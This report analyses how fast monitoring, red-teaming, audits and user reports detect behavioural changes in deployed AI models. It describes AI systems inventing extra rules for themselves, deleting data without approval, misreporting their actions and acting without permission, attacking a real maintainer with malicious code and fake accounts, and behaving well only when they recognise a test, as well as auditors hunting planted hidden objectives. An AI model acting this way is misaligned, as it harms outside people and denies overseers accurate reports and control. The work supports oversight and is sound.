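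OpenAI had partial warning of this as well. In its report on the model, OpenAI noted that GPT-5.6 took unacceptable actions, which include deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did in simulated tests. The tests found the general tendency before release, and users then discovered a specific way it caused damage.

Subtle changes are slow to surface even when they affect every user, as the weeks of unsuccessful testing of the length limit show. The most recent complaints about Claude, from November 2026, may also involve a subtle change. According to Infobae, Anthropic explained that Claude sometimes invents extra rules for itself during long tasks and keeps following them after they stop being useful. The company has seen this in two models and in its own internal work, but there is no start date from which to measure the delay in detection.

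The contrast between days and weeks is at most suggestive, because there are so few incidents. The fast and slow cases also involve different companies and products. A user can notice flattery in a single chat answer, but may need to work with a coding agent for an hour before noticing that it has lost track of its reasons.

### Incidents missing from the record

Nearly all of these dates come from the companies responsible, which have reasons to present themselves well and are the only ones with the logs. Small contradictions show that some of the dates are approximate. Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) says one bug affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5, but the postmortem says Anthropic rolled it back from Haiku 3.5 on September 4. Anthropic says it restored high effort as the default in Claude Code on April 7, 2026, but a week later Nolan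 was still reporting a plan to test that default for business customers. InfoQ mentions a user who found that the system prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit.

The larger problem is selection, because the table can include only changes that somebody eventually found. The Codex start-up fault would be missing if one developer hadn't kept looking after OpenAI published its findings. A fault that began in 2025 and is still unnoticed would have a longer delay than any in the table, so the average delay in known incidents probably underestimates the delay for subtle faults.

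Problems that were caught quickly are also missing from the incident record. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found this before any customer had the model, so there was no incident from which to measure a detection time.

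Companies also have little reason to write a postmortem about a fault that an automatic alarm caught before customers complained. Published incidents would therefore make user reports look like the best way to detect faults even if telemetry caught most of them first. Automatic alarms are routine for slow responses and outages, which are easy to measure on every request. OpenAI says its system for investigating performance alerts in ChatGPT handled more than 1,700 investigations in just over three months and found the cause in over 600.

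## How quickly red-teaming and external audits reveal a change

Unlike users, who come across faults by accident, red-teamers and auditors look for them. Each search takes skilled people days or weeks, so searches happen at intervals, and a change can begin at any point between them.

### The wait between checks

Suppose a company has its system checked every *d* days, and each check catches a given change with probability *q*, independently of the earlier checks. A change that begins at a random time waits *d*/2 days on average for the first check. Catching it takes 1/*q* checks on average, so another 1/*q* − 1 intervals have to pass:

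mean detection delay = *d*/2 + *d*(1/*q* − 1) = *d*(1/*q* − 1/2)

| Check | Interval (days) | Chance of a catch | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly audit that never misses | 90 | 100% | 45 |
| Quarterly audit | 90 | 50% | 135 |
| Weekly red-teaming | 7 | 25% | 24.5 |
| Daily automated attacks | 1 | 5% | 19.5 |

A daily check that misses a change 95% of the time still detects it sooner, on average, than a perfect quarterly audit. But the formula doesn't account for false alarms. If the daily check also raised an alarm on 5% of days when nothing had changed, an alarm would not be evidence of a change. The formula also leaves out the time a check takes, so if auditors need three weeks to do the work and report, those weeks must be added to the delay.

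Spreading the same effort more evenly also shortens the average delay before detection. Suppose a new fault appears once in 100,000 attempts, and the company can make 300,000 attempts a quarter. Making them all at once catches the fault 95% of the time, with a mean delay of 50 days. Making 3,333 a day catches it only 3.3% of the time on any one day, but the mean delay falls to 30 days. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a version of this that cybersecurity teams already use, continuous automated red-teaming, which assesses defences in real time instead of through periodic manual exercises. Spreading effort evenly suits human teams less well, because they need time to learn how a system behaves before their attacks are any good.

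### When every audit misses the same thing

The formula assumes that a second audit has an independent chance of catching what the first one missed. That may not be true if both audits use the same tools and checklist.

Suppose half of all changes are easy to detect, with a 90% chance of being caught in each quarterly audit, and the other half are hard, with a 10% chance. The mean delay is 55 days for easy changes and 855 for hard ones, or 455 days overall. If every change had the average 50% chance of being caught, the mean delay would be only 135 days. If the audits can't detect the hard changes at all, running more of them won't help.

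In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, and by July 30 it had disclosed three. The automated search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the set in August while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. The set included a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

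Repeating the July search might well have missed the same files. Anthropic instead scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The incidents were faults during testing rather than changes in a deployed product, but they illustrate how an outside audit can help even before the auditors start work, because preparing for METR made staff go through the files differently.

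### How many attempts a rare failure takes

If a behaviour appears with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* reaches ln(20), about 3, so about 3/*p* attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Testers need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary requests. If skilled prompting raises the rate to 1 in 100, they need about 300. This thousandfold reduction is the best argument for red-teaming, but the company can't infer from the failure rate under attack how many ordinary customers will run into the problem.

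The same rule limits what a team can conclude from finding no failures. If 300 attempts produce none, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under its style of attack is below about 1%.

### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/*p* rule assumes that every attempt has the same probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, but some prompts are far more likely to produce it than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to produce. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour, by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence. A prompt that got a refusal may turn out to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer.

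The method then extrapolates from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. It assumes that −ln *p*, where *p* is the worst prompt's probability of success, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts succeeds 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 1,000. −ln *p* therefore falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should succeed about 2% of the time.

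When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

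Forecasting from a smaller set of prompts reduces the number of requests by less when the tester can't read probabilities directly and has to estimate them by sampling. Sampling 100 answers to each of 900 prompts takes 90,000 requests, as many as trying each prompt in the larger set once. The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts over time.

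Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a warning of how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour. They didn't test this, but in principle it could reveal a change sooner, because the probability could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before anybody received a harmful answer.

### A bad output isn't yet a change

A failure that red-teamers find today may be an old one, so to show a change they have to attack the previous version too. This takes considerably more attempts than finding a failure. Suppose a team makes 300 attempts on each version and sees three failures in the new one and none in the old. If the versions were equally likely to fail, all three failures would fall on the new one by chance one time in eight. With five failures, this would happen one time in 32, which meets the usual 5% standard. If the new version fails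 at a rate of 1 in 100, the team needs about 915 attempts on each version to have a 95% chance of seeing at least five failures. That is 1,830 attempts in total, six times the 300 needed to see one failure. If the old version already failed once in 200 attempts, the team needs about 6,400 on each.

The comparison also has to hold the red-teamers constant, because people learn, share techniques and get better tools between rounds. If a team's success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 in spring to 1 in 100 in autumn, the model may have become ten times easier to break, or the team may have become ten times better at breaking it. Replaying the autumn attacks on the spring version helps to distinguish the two, but it is biased towards finding that the model became easier to break, because the team developed those attacks on the autumn version and they exploit its weaknesses. In a fair test, the same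 people search for new attacks on both versions, with the same tools and hours, and preferably without knowing which is which.

That is possible only while the old version still exists. A general impression, such as the expert testers' sense that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, is even harder to compare across versions.

### Auditors against planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data.

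Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor instead in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if a judge decided that any of them was right. They ran the auditor 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

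The last column of the table applies the periodic-check formula to these success rates, for an audit every 90 days.

| Auditor's tools | Access needed | Success rate | Mean delay, quarterly audits (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | Prompt format | 58.0% | at least 110 |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Prompt format | 53.2% | at least 124 |
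| Many prompts with the start of the answer filled in | Prompt format | 51.6% | at least 129 |
| Ordinary chat | Chat | 35.5% | at least 209 |
| Chat plus summaries of standard test conversations | Chat | 30.9% | at least 246 |
| Chat plus "honesty steering" of the model's internal activity | Model internals | 22.3% | at least 359 |

The delays are minimums because the auditor's success varied between behaviours. In one group of models, the auditor uncovered a hidden scepticism about AI regulation through ordinary chat in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, quarterly audits would take nearly four years on average to find it. With pre-filled answers, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, which would reduce the average to 51 days.

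The tools also differed in which behaviours they tended to miss. Using ordinary chat, the auditor found a bias towards animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. With the summaries of standard conversations, it found the bias in 37 and the habit in 41. Alternating between the two tools would therefore be safer than repeating either, even though the summaries lowered the overall success rate.

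More access to a model didn't always make audits more successful. The best tools required control over the prompt's format, which ordinary chat products don't offer, but not access to the model's internals. Auditors also didn't always use good tools well. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered a plain version of text continuation, the auditor never used it in two-thirds of runs. In other runs, the auditor had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, for example by mistaking a model's growing enthusiasm for flattery. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

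AuditBench limits the auditor by tokens, not hours. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 25,000 in about four minutes, so even with slow tools the audit is short compared with a 90-day interval. Running the ordinary-chat audit every day would reduce the minimum delay from 209 days to 2.3 days. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a newer auditor would probably succeed more often.

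False alarms are the obstacle to a daily audit. Sheshadri's auditor was told that each model had a hidden behaviour and had to make ten guesses, so it would also have made ten guesses about an unaltered model. A useful monitor must also check each guess against the model's previous version.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 altered models from AuditBench, based on Qwen3-14B, with the unaltered Qwen. The study set two criteria in advance. Given prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, an altered model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than the unaltered model, by a margin whose 95% interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The other six may still have had the behaviour in a weaker form, but they failed even though the researchers, unlike a real auditor,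 knew what had been planted and which prompts should reveal it.

Short reviews of real models have also missed concerning behaviours. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it allowed wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours appeared only in later, monitored use. Anthropic found it hard to test long tasks on a live network in so short a time, and a one-day review cannot reveal a behaviour that takes two days of work to emerge.

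### Models that recognise a test

On July 28, 2026, during a cybersecurity test, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The alert came from telemetry rather than from the test itself. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that some of the agents in the test had been acting against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's analysis of the model's behaviour, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), followed on October 23, 87 days after the alert.

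For the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and ran eight models through them. Every model faced the same scenarios, which meets the requirement of an equal search.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
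| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance. But the written reasoning in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and this was much more common in the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or only recognise the test better.

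A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system misbehaves at rate *m* in real use, recognises a test with probability *r*, and always behaves well when it does. Then

measured rate = *m* × (1 − *r*)

Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise the test about 99.5% of the time for recognition alone to explain the fall from 60% to 0.3%. That seems high, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so we can't tell from that reasoning whether it did.

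Test recognition can also hide a change completely if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. An old version that otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time and recognises 20% of tests has a measured rate of 8%. A new version that otherwise misbehaves 20% of the time and recognises 60% of tests has the same measured rate, although the real rate has doubled. Running more tests won't reveal the change. A model that deliberately concealed its behaviour would weaken all these checks further.

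The opposite error is also possible, because a model that treats its environment as fake may attack more freely. GPT-6 Astra's outputs described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs. This may partly explain why two tests showed clear but opposite changes between the same pair of models. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 7% for Sol to 32% for Astra.

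OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the next version. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. These results are consistent with worse underlying behaviour, but also with no change if recognising a test made no difference. OpenAI had already cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

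What a model says in an interview can differ from what it does during a task, so interviews can't replace observation. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July task in simulation from a point just before the attack, and edited the model's notes to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, although when asked directly it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm.

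Replaying a real incident lets evaluators compare models from the same starting point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replay, in which Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. But an incident can be replayed only after someone has noticed it.

### Legal deadlines start when the company knows

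The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both require companies to report certain incidents, but neither limits how long a company may take to notice one.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
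| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No fixed number of days |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |

The day counts under Article 73 are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. But the 15-day deadline starts only when the provider notices the incident, so a company that takes 200 days to notice and another 15 to report has still met it. Better monitoring would make the deadline start sooner, which gives a careless company little reason to look harder. To offset this, the EU separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, but that requirement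 sets no maximum detection delay either.

Most behavioural changes would not trigger either law's deadline, because both laws cover serious harm or danger. A routing fault that makes a chatbot's answers worse for a month doesn't normally qualify.

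## Putting unlike monitoring methods on one scale

A dashboard that scores every conversation and an audit held every quarter can be compared by one figure: how many days pass, on average, before each detects the same change, given the same number of false alarms. For a monitor that runs continuously, converting the least possible delay from observations into days gives

mean delay ≈ *H* + ln(*rT*)/(*rD*)

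Here *r* is the number of observations a day, *T* is the number of days the operator allows between false alarms, and *D* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence per observation. The average run length (ARL) is *rT*, and *rD* is the evidence, in nats, that the monitor collects per day after a change. The handling time, *H*, is how long an observation takes to reach the monitor and be processed. A scorer that runs every midnight adds half a day to *H* on average.

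Doubling *r* or *D* roughly halves the second term, but no amount of extra data reduces *H*.

### One invented change

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day, and an update raises its harmful answers from 1 to 2 per 100,000 conversations, or from 10 to 20 a day. The table compares four ways of detecting this change, with *T* set to 365 days and handling time set to zero. All the inputs are illustrative.

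| Method | Evidence per day (nats) | Simple formula (days) | Closer approximation (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer on every conversation | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Scorer that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 others | 0.04 | 490 | 49 |
| 1,000 targeted probes a day, with failures rising from 5% to 10% | 21 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Quarterly audit that catches the change 80% of the time | – | 68 | 68 |

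The audit's delay comes from the periodic-check formula and assumes that the auditors raise no false alarms.

The last column uses the closer approximation from earlier, which puts the imperfect scorer ahead of the audit. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis, 2014) gives this approximation as exact for a continuous random path. The simple formula puts the scorer far behind the audit, at 490 days, which is longer than an alarm that goes off at random about once a year would take. The simple formula fails here because the imperfect scorer yields only about 15 nats of evidence a year, compared with about 1,400 for the perfect scorer and 7,500 for the probes.

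Even 49 days is optimistic. When harm doubles, the number of conversations the imperfect scorer flags each day rises by 0.9%, from about 1,009 to 1,018. The monitor couldn't distinguish that from a 1% rise in false flags caused by a slight shift in users' questions.

The probes are fastest because they test for trouble where someone has already guessed it will be. Their figure also assumes that the operator spreads them through the day. A single daily batch would provide 21 nats, usually more than enough for an alarm, but it would run half a day after the change on average.

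User reports fit on the same scale. If one harmful answer in ten leads to a recognisable report, reports rise from one to two a day, and detection takes about 10 days plus the time people take to write their reports. If nobody separates those reports from 1,000 other complaints a day, the daily total rises from 1,001 to 1,002, and detection takes about 250 days.

### What could reverse the ranking

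The next table changes one input for each method and again uses the closer approximation.

| Method | Delay before (days) | Changed input | Delay after (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scorer | 1.6 | 5,000 conversations a day | about 70 |
| Imperfect scorer | 49 | Wrongly flags 1 in 100 | 150 |
| Probes | 0.4 | Failures rise from 5% to only 5.5% | 14 |
| Audit | 68 | Monthly instead of quarterly | 22.5 |

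On a small service, even a perfect scorer is no faster than the quarterly audit, because harmful answers are too rare. False flags slow the imperfect scorer much more than missed harm does. Catching every harmful answer would reduce its delay only from 49 days to 43, whereas cutting false flags to 1 in 10,000 would reduce it to 11. A monthly audit would be faster than the original scorer if auditors had a third as long for each audit and still caught the change 80% of the time.

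The probes have the least predictable delay. If the update causes harm only on topics the probes don't cover, *D* is zero and any alarm they raise is a false one.

All these figures for continuous monitors assume that the operator knows what the change will look like. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, survey what happens when the operator monitors *K* streams of data and doesn't know how far each will move. In the worst case, the evidence needed is at least about

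ln(ARL) + (*K*/2) × ln(ln(ARL))

plus a constant. With an ARL of 1,000 and 100 streams, the first term is 6.9 nats and the second is 97. The bound describes very long ARLs, so the sum isn't a forecast, but it shows how ignorance of the change can cost more than protection against false alarms.

The choice of detector usually matters less. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) found a significant difference between these two standard detectors only for small shifts in the mean of normally distributed data.

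### Several monitors at once

An operator who runs two monitors and acts on the first alarm detects a change at least as soon as with either monitor alone at the same settings, but gets false alarms from both. To keep the total at one false alarm a year, each monitor must be stricter. As with slices of traffic, each of *N* monitors then needs at most ln(*N*) more nats of evidence to raise an alarm, which takes about ln(*N*)/(*rD*) more days.

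That added delay falls mainly on slow monitors. If the probes and the imperfect scorer equally share an allowance of one false alarm a year, the probes take 48 minutes longer and the scorer takes 64 days instead of 49. Giving the probes a tenth of the allowance and the scorer the rest works better, with delays of 0.5 days for the probes and 51 days for the scorer. Halme and Koivunen describe the general version, in which each detector has a weight *p*, the weights add up to 1, and each detector's threshold rises by ln(1/*p*).

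The scorer is very unlikely to raise the first alarm in this example. The operator would keep it for changes that the probes don't cover.

When several streams change together, combining their evidence detects the change faster than waiting for one stream to raise an alarm alone. A simple way to combine independent streams is to add their CUSUM totals, and Halme and Koivunen note that this works well even if the change reaches the streams at different times. But streams that haven't changed add only noise to the total. In the survey's simulations with 100 streams, methods designed for a change in a few streams were fastest when one stream changed, and lost their advantage as more streams changed. An operator choosing a method therefore needs some idea of how many streams a fault will affect.

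Adding evidence also helps less if the monitors make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel of *k* is worth is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18, and no panel with that correlation could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

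*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation, 0.206, among ten judges, which made them worth 3.51 independent judges. Using a different model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

Both studies measured errors on single items, not detection delays. But the same formula applies to monitoring if a change shifts every judge's score equally and the noise is equally correlated between every pair of judges. Nine judges like Kohli's would then give 2.18 times as much evidence per answer as one, and cut the delay to a little under half at nine times the cost. Correlation can help if the change affects only one stream. For example, an operator who sends the same prompts to the deployed model and an unchanged copy can subtract the noise they share.

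Monitors complement each other more when they work differently. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a lightweight monitor that reads an agent's telemetry and a judge that reads its work. On one set of runs, the judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which the agent's information had been corrupted. The telemetry monitor caught all of the corrupted cases.

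Easily collected data can also supplement scarce data of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues built a risk monitor that combines scarce human labels with plentiful labels from a model, and tested it on question answering. The true risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone, so adding the model's labels shortened the delay by about 12%.

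### Deciding where to look

An operator who can't check every stream has to choose which to check next. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rule in which the operator follows one stream until its CUSUM total either reaches the alarm threshold or falls back to zero, then moves to the next. Under another rule, the operator checks the streams with the highest totals and adds a small amount to the total of every unchecked stream so that none is ignored for long.

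Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *FAST* that when an operator can take only a limited number of measurements at a time, the shortest possible detection delay depends on the most informative set they could have chosen, which nobody knows in advance. Concentrating on measurements that look informative speeds up detection if the guess is right, but exploring the others too little can leave a local change undetected. This is a reason to use most of the 1,000 daily probes on known dangers and rotate the rest through other topics.

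### A cheap alarm followed by a slow investigation

Running an expensive test only when a cheap one looks suspicious can save a lot of money without much delay. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, analyse a version with three steps:

1. Start with the expensive test and add up its evidence. If the total reaches ln(ARL), raise the alarm.
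2. If the total falls below zero, switch to the cheap test. The further below zero it fell, the more evidence the cheap test must supply to bring it back.
3. Return to the expensive test, with the total at zero, once the cheap evidence has made up the deficit or the cheap test has run a set maximum number of times.

Only the expensive test can raise the alarm, so the cheap one can't add false alarms. The operator can choose how often the expensive test runs before a change. Lubenia and Banerjee prove that the worst-case delay is longer than if the expensive test ran all the time, but by an amount that doesn't grow with the average run length to a false alarm (ARL).

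That amount can still be large, because it includes the maximum number of cheap tests in a row. In one of their settings, the expensive test runs about 1% of the time and the maximum is 200. By the simple formula, running the expensive test all the time would detect the change in about 14 observations at an ARL of 1,000. The worst case requires a very unlucky history, so the average delay is shorter. The maximum is still worth keeping, because it brings back the expensive test even when the cheap one can't detect the change at all.

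More moderate reductions in the number of observations add little delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a related method that skips observations while a change looks unlikely. With normally distributed data, it cut the number of observations by more than half and kept the delay within 10% of the best possible.

In the invented example, an operator could let the imperfect scorer raise a false alarm every month instead of every year, and follow each alarm with a two-day investigation that always reaches the right answer. The scorer's delay would fall from 49 days to 13, so the operator would know the answer after 15 days on average. Investigating every 30 days without any scorer would take 17 days on average, so an alarm based on so little evidence saves only two days. At the same false-alarm rate, the probes would raise the alarm after about six hours. Logprob tracking, which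 Chauvin and colleagues propose as a first stage, should also be judged by how much sooner it starts the investigation than a schedule would.

The imperfect scorer is much more useful for choosing which conversations to examine. Suppose a second, accurate check covers all of the roughly 1,000 conversations it flags each day. When the behaviour changes, confirmed harmful answers rise from 9 to 18 a day, and detection takes less than two days, almost as fast as with the perfect scorer. If the second check covers only a random 100 of the flagged conversations each day, detection takes 11 days. The second check helps because it adds information that the count of flags doesn't contain.

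Companies already use this design to filter single messages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that costs about three times as much to run. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost, which implies that roughly a tenth of exchanges reach the second. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The paper cites a similar system that kept most of the larger classifier's performance at little extra cost. Neither paper measures how fast an operator would notice a behavioural change.

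Staging fails if the first stage is too weak to clear many items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a test in which a cheap judge that performed near chance passed 92% to 100% of items to the expensive judge. Escalation also doesn't help when both stages make the same mistakes.

The second stage may also be weaker than its designers expect. Dubey first assumed a judge that detected 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy steps, but the measured rates were 55% and 5%. With the measured rates, the staged system's share of recovered detections fell from 82% to 43%.

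Dubey's telemetry monitor also needed recalibration for each model. When calibrated on one model and used on another, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. An operator who replaces a model on purpose would therefore have to recalibrate the first stage and would have little protection until then.

### Do cheap signals give early warning?

Some signals are easy to collect because nobody needs to know the right answer. If they changed before accuracy fell, an operator could act before users got wrong answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this in 100-turn conversations where three models had to track things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. When the models could see the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when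 the questions didn't get harder.

The study monitored several measures of answer quality. Three didn't need the right answer: consistency (whether repeated answers agree), coherence (whether the steps of the reasoning avoid contradicting each other) and stability (whether repeated explanations resemble each other). In GPT-4o mini, the only model with complete data for all three, they hardly reflected the collapse:

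| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it coherently and give the same wrong answer every time. Consistency did fall, but mostly after accuracy had collapsed.

Şenol applied five detectors to these measures: CUSUM; its relative Page–Hinkley; EWMA, which tracks a smoothed average; DDM, which flags a rise in the error rate above its earlier low; and ADWIN, which compares older and newer parts of a window whose length adapts. To match their false-alarm rates, Şenol gave each detector the most sensitive threshold that set off an alarm in no more than 5% of conversations with constant difficulty. A signal counted as an early warning only if its alarm came before the alarm on accuracy itself, kept to that false-alarm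 rate and worked across models, and no signal met all three conditions.

The collapse was hard to detect because it began at the first turn, before any detector had seen normal behaviour, and also affected the conversations meant for calibration. Şenol therefore ran a second set in which the model received a correct summary instead of the transcript. Accuracy then held up until the questions became harder at a planned turn. In a later analysis of these conversations with a more sensitive CUSUM, coherence raised an alarm in 5 to 8 of each model's 18 changed conversations. When both coherence and accuracy raised an alarm, coherence did so first in 3 of 5 conversations for GPT-4o mini, 0 of 2 for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 7 for Gemma 3 12B.

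With only 12 constant conversations per model, the 5% false-alarm rate is uncertain. Even if none of the 12 sets off an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 22%. The models are also old or small, and the study didn't test token probabilities, which might give more warning. It also looked at change within a growing conversation, which differs from an update to a deployed model. The result is therefore a reason for caution about these signals, but it doesn't prove that they fail everywhere.

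Part of the problem is that one conversation provides little data. If accuracy starts at 80%, a test on 20 answers with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is at least 24 percentage points. Pooling the same turns from 6 conversations reduces this threshold to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. The detectors in the study needed larger drops of about 50, 20 and 10 points for 1, 6 and 18 conversations. An operator with many simultaneous users can pool their conversations, but pooling doesn't help if the signal stays flat or moves the wrong way.

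*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports better results for warnings within a single agent's run. On 72 test runs, 38 of which ended in a safety violation, its predictor detected over 90% of violations with false alarms on under 15% of safe runs. A language-model judge detected 53%, with false alarms on 38%. The predictor is meant to flag runs heading towards a violation, but an unchanged agent can have such runs too. To detect a behavioural change, an operator would have to count the warnings over many runs and test whether their rate had risen.

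Early warning also needs time between the first sign and the harm. Dubey tested the telemetry monitor on 1,882 runs from an outside collection. The monitor used a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, and it detected only 4.8% of failures. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the onset.
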